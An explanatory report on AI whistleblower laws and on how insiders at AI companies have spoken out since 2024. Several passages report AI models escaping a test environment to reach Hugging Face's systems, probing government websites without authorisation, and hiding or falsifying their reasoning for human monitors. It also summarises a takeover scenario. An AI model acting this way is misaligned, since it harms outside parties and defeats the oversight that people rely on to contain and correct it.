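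A third version appeared in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would protect employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but would not require companies to provide SB 53's anonymous channel or notify staff of their rights. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Obernolte's office, lists audits and incident reports among the act's requirements but no whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act had not passed by December either, and the broader bill was still a discussion draft.

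These proposals could also weaken state law through pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but the main federal attempts to override them had not produced a statute by 29 November 2026, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). State whistleblower protections therefore remain in place, and their future depends on the wording Congress chooses.

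The clearest threat is the Great American draft, which would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office described California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier safety laws as "federalized" under the draft (Roll Call, 2026). A safety researcher in California could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and gain only a right to report breaches of federal AI law. General whistleblower laws, including New York's, should remain enforceable because the draft exempts laws that are not specific to AI.

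The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Whistleblowing is not on that list, so SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive. But if the federal law overrode SB 53's transparency duties, employees would have fewer violations to report. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force, and Democrats take control of the House in January. As of September, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill that would override state AI laws, but they had published no text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

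### An employee who foresees an escape

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Suppose she worked on safety at OpenAI in California and thought the test environment would not contain the model.

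SB 53 probably covers her, and it lists evading a developer's control as a way a catastrophe could happen. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the escape could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, and a break-in at one company might do neither. She would have a stronger case if OpenAI had skipped a containment measure that it promised in its published framework, because she could then report a violation.

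A colleague in New York would face no such threshold but would have to explain how an intrusion into another company's computers endangered public health or safety. A colleague in the EU might argue that the company had breached its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks from its most capable models.

S. 1792 fits her concern better because it includes national security and requires no particular scale of harm. But OpenAI could reply that the test environment was its appropriate response, and she would have to show, before the environment had failed, that it was inadequate. The Great American draft would help her mainly after an escape, because it requires the developer to report any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident. If OpenAI didn't report the escape, she could report that failure.

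| Law or proposal | She tells a manager | She tells a regulator | She tells a newspaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California (in force) | Protects her if she reasonably fears a catastrophe or believes the company broke the Act | Same conditions | No protection |
| General whistleblower law, New York (in force) | Protects a colleague there if the danger to health or safety is substantial and specific | Same, normally after an attempt to notify the employer | No protection |
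| EU law (in force) | Protects a colleague there who reports a breach of EU law | Same condition | Possible protection if earlier reports failed or danger is imminent |
| S. 1792 and the similar defence-bill amendment (not law) | Would protect her if the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Same condition; Congress also counts | No protection |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Would protect a report that the company violated federal AI law | Same condition | Probably no protection |

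### How much did lawmakers take from the letter?

The scandal over OpenAI's contracts seems to have done more to bring about the federal bill than the letter did. Chuck Grassley's office gave restrictive NDAs and severance agreements as the reason for the bill in its press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which mentioned his 2024 letter to Altman but not the signatories' letter. Bullock and Arnold likewise credit the controversy over the exit paperwork with helping to convince lawmakers. Coons, like the signatories, argued that companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators or the public do, but he said he had "long been concerned" about this.

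A few weeks later, in June 2025, 22 organisations cited the letter when they urged the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill. They used it as evidence that NDAs and fear of retaliation were silencing people, a point Grassley's office repeated in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. This shows that the letter helped the bill's supporters make their case, but not that it prompted the bill, which already existed by then. Saunders's Senate testimony in September 2024 gave the signatories a more direct way to influence Congress.

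The California Senate passed whistleblower protections for AI employees two weeks before the letter came out. They were part of SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024 and which was more demanding than his later AI safety bill, SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He then convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report on frontier AI policy refers to the signatories' demands, according to AIWI. SB 53 cites that report in its opening findings.

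That is the best-documented path from the letter to a law, but it is indirect. Wiener had filed SB 53 before the experts reported, and he had already put whistleblower clauses in its predecessor. The letter probably made those clauses easier to defend. SB 53's anonymous channel to directors resembles part of the letter's second principle, but the law omits the signatories' more distinctive request for an independent organisation to receive reports.

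## Do insiders speak more freely now, and what became of the signatories?

Insiders at AI companies are far more willing to voice alarm publicly than they were in June 2024, but much of the news from inside the companies still comes from anonymous sources. The letter's seven named signatories have mostly done well since, but they were never a good test of how risky it is to speak out.

### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

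Kokotajlo has become the best known of the seven. He founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. On 3 April 2025 he and four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland, published the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* follows, month by month, a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses its AI systems to do AI research, so that each generation helps build the next.

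In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve about 50% faster in early 2026 than they would without AI help. By March 2027, the company has a system that codes better than any human, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as people could manage alone. That autumn, staff find evidence that the latest model is working against them, and an insider warns the public by leaking their memo to The New York Times, the kind of act the letter's fourth principle was meant to protect. The leak forces a committee of executives and officials to choose between racing against China and slowing down. If the company keeps racing, AI wipes out humanity by about 2030. If it slows down, researchers go back to models whose reasoning they can read, and people survive, though a handful of them hold enormous power.

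The scenario reached people whom few AI forecasts reach, including JD Vance, the US vice-president, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times that it did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. The most detailed technical criticism came from the blogger titotal, who examined the model behind the scenario's dates. One of the model's growth curves reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of AI's starting capability, so the data mattered less than readers might have assumed. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and revised the model.

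The title also misled people. When the scenario came out, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo thought the decisive advances were about as likely to come after 2028 as before. By late 2025 he had moved his estimate to around 2030. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved the forecasts earlier again. All the forecasters involved now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow base for such a large shift. Still, Farhadi's dismissal looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the scenario's central feedback loop seems to have started.

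Kokotajlo was free to criticise OpenAI because he refused to sign its exit agreement, but most of his former colleagues could do the same only a few weeks later, when the company released former staff from that restriction in May 2024. He is still bound by the confidentiality agreement he accepted on joining, and AIWI records that he wrote at the time that he was "still not completely free to speak". He can call OpenAI reckless and predict what it will build, but he can't safely describe an unreleased model or an internal memo he saw there. A scenario about an invented company suits his position, although readers can't tell how much of it is based on what he learned at OpenAI.

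### The other six

Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he had planned to leave OpenAI quietly to avoid causing problems for colleagues who stayed, but the non-disparagement agreement changed his mind. He also describes an earlier argument inside the company, in which he and several others pressed it not to release models it rated as high or critical risks unless it could first reduce the danger. OpenAI made that commitment. By the time he wrote, many or all of the people who had spoken up had left.

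Saunders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He said that for long periods, security flaws at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get round access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The letter had contained no disclosure as specific as that. He now works at Anthropic, according to AIWI, whose 2026 profiles of the signatories also cover the other five:

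- Daniel Ziegler is at Anthropic too, on a team that looks for weaknesses in the company's own alignment work.
- Jacob Hilton is executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety.
- Neel Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads the team that tries to work out what neural networks learn internally.
- Carroll Wainwright has worked since August 2024 at an organisation he does not name on his LinkedIn profile.
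- Ramana Kumar's present job is unknown, but he leads an open-source project that uses mathematical proof to check software for the Ethereum blockchain.

In April 2025, four of the signatories, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright, joined eight other former OpenAI employees in asking to file a brief in Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to restructure. Lessig, who had represented the letter's signatories, also represented this group. They argued that OpenAI had used its non-profit's control over the business to recruit staff who cared about safety, and that removing that control would violate its mission. A month later, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the brief's influence is unclear.

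Hammond predicted that such clever people would always find work, and he seems to have been right about the named signatories. At least three of the seven work at leading AI companies, and two more run non-profits in the field. But most of them did not put their jobs at much risk by signing. Ziegler had left OpenAI three years earlier. Nanda was the only one still employed by a company the group addressed, and he said publicly when he signed that he had nothing to warn about there. Saunders and Ziegler found jobs at a rival of the company they had criticised, which is easier than keeping a job at the one they had criticised.

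The four OpenAI employees who signed anonymously while still working there could tell us more. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI identified them, whether they were promoted or whether they left. If any of them suffered for signing, judging by the named signatories alone would make it look safer than it was.

### Voicing an opinion

An insider can speak out by voicing an opinion while keeping the job, resigning and saying why, passing information to a journalist anonymously, or disclosing it under their own name. The risks and trends differ greatly among these four options.

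Insiders now voice their opinions much more often. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, one of its co-founders, several co-founders of Anthropic, and vice-presidents at Meta and Google among the signatories. They wanted the option to gain time if AI began to improve faster than people could understand or control it, but did not demand an immediate pause.

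Comparing the number of signatures exaggerates the contrast with 2024. The thirteen signatories of the earlier letter asked their employers to give up power over staff, and OpenAI did not accept their principles. The signatories of July 2026 asked a government to act, and they disclosed nothing confidential by signing. Employees who signed alongside their company's chief scientist were hardly defying the company. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Altman had suggested on a podcast that week that the industry might have to slow down.

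Staff had also voiced such opinions before the 2024 letter. In May 2023 many employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with all three chief executives, signed a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Some staff have since become blunter about their own employers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2024 no current OpenAI employee would put their name to a request for a reporting channel. But Anthropic may simply tolerate such candour more than OpenAI does, since its leaders often talk about catastrophic risk themselves.

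### Resigning in public

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had announced his resignation from Anthropic the day before. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc explains, he thought their safety work was real but inadequate under such competitive pressure. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed that someone else would move faster if they stopped, and he did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

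Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Coxon is a whistleblower only in a loose sense, because his posts gave his judgement of the companies. They carried weight because he had given up a job at one of them. He said he was leaving the industry, which neither Saunders nor Ziegler has done.

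Insiders were resigning publicly before the 2024 letter. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak about AI's dangers, and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, complained about its safety culture when he resigned in May 2024. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and, writing in The New York Times, criticised its advertising plans. These examples suggest that public resignations have become more common, but the companies have also hired many more people who could resign.

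### Leaking anonymously

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished version of the article, notes that the reporters saw the messages. This is good evidence that the employees gave the warning, but it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the escape.

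OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took every safety report seriously and had dedicated channels for them, but recognised that it needed to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). The article, a Chinese summary of the Times report, also quotes Kokotajlo, who blamed OpenAI's poor security and sloppy training but said other AI companies were not much better. Kokotajlo, a former employee, gave his opinion by name, while the workers who knew about the emails stayed anonymous because they were not authorised to speak.

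Two months later, Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen unnamed sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Sources said that these models were hard or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive version of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

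OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither reply denied the central claim. But the sources were people familiar with the internal debates, and some of what they said was opinion. Readers can't tell how many worked directly with the models or how many colleagues disagreed.

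Anonymous leaks have probably become more common, but the available counts can't confirm it. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* identifies six named cases and sixteen anonymous ones, the latter between March 2025 and February 2026, and concludes that anonymous reporting is far outpacing public disclosure. But the named cases span many years and include Facebook and Tesla, and one of them covers all the letter's signatories. AIWI also gives no count for the year before the letter, so its figures show that anonymity is a common choice but not how much more common it has become.

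Anonymity may also be getting weaker, because a company can use AI to identify a source without a witness. In one of the sixteen cases, OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team used it to compare news stories containing leaked information with internal communications and work out which employees had seen that information.

### Disclosing under one's own name

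Few insiders have publicly disclosed non-public facts under their own names. Saunders did so in his Senate testimony, which he gave by invitation after he had left OpenAI. Markov's court declaration about Altman also came from a former employee. For current staff, the most worrying cases involve people who say they spoke only through the proper channels.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president in charge of its product policy team. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal, she had told colleagues that the company's safeguards against child-exploitation material were too weak and that it could not reliably keep teenagers out of adult mode. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she called absolutely false, and denied that her dismissal was linked to her concerns.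 The timing is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't establish which account is true.

The same problem arose that autumn when OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" that the July letter's signatories used. Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email, access that it had originally given her for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove.

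Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, and he denied doing so. All three also denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

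OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it may have legitimate reasons to keep personnel files private. But colleagues deciding whether to speak don't know what the three did wrong, if anything, so they can't tell which conduct is safe. The three wrote that their dismissals had made current staff "afraid to speak". They aren't neutral on this, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them.

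Disputes like this also predate the letter. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that he had earlier angered managers by sending the board a memo about poor security. More than two years later, staff still can't be sure when OpenAI will treat consulting outsiders as leaking.

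### Why insiders speak more

Events caused most of the surge in public warnings, with the 2024 letter at best a small factor. The July 2026 letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and WNYC reported that the attack had contributed to Coxon's resignation. In September AI companies disclosed further incidents, including some in which OpenAI's models probed government websites without authorisation.

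Executives also made it safer to agree with Coxon once he had spoken. Days after he resigned, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The executives' statements came too late to explain why Coxon himself spoke.

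The end of most non-disparagement clauses probably also helped. Before May 2024, someone leaving OpenAI who wrote what Coxon wrote could have lost equity worth millions of dollars. By 2026, Anthropic had promised not to use such clauses to discourage safety criticism, so Coxon should not have faced that threat. Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox report did more to win this freedom than the letter did. This freedom covers only criticism, which may be why insiders now give their opinions by name but still mostly leak facts anonymously.
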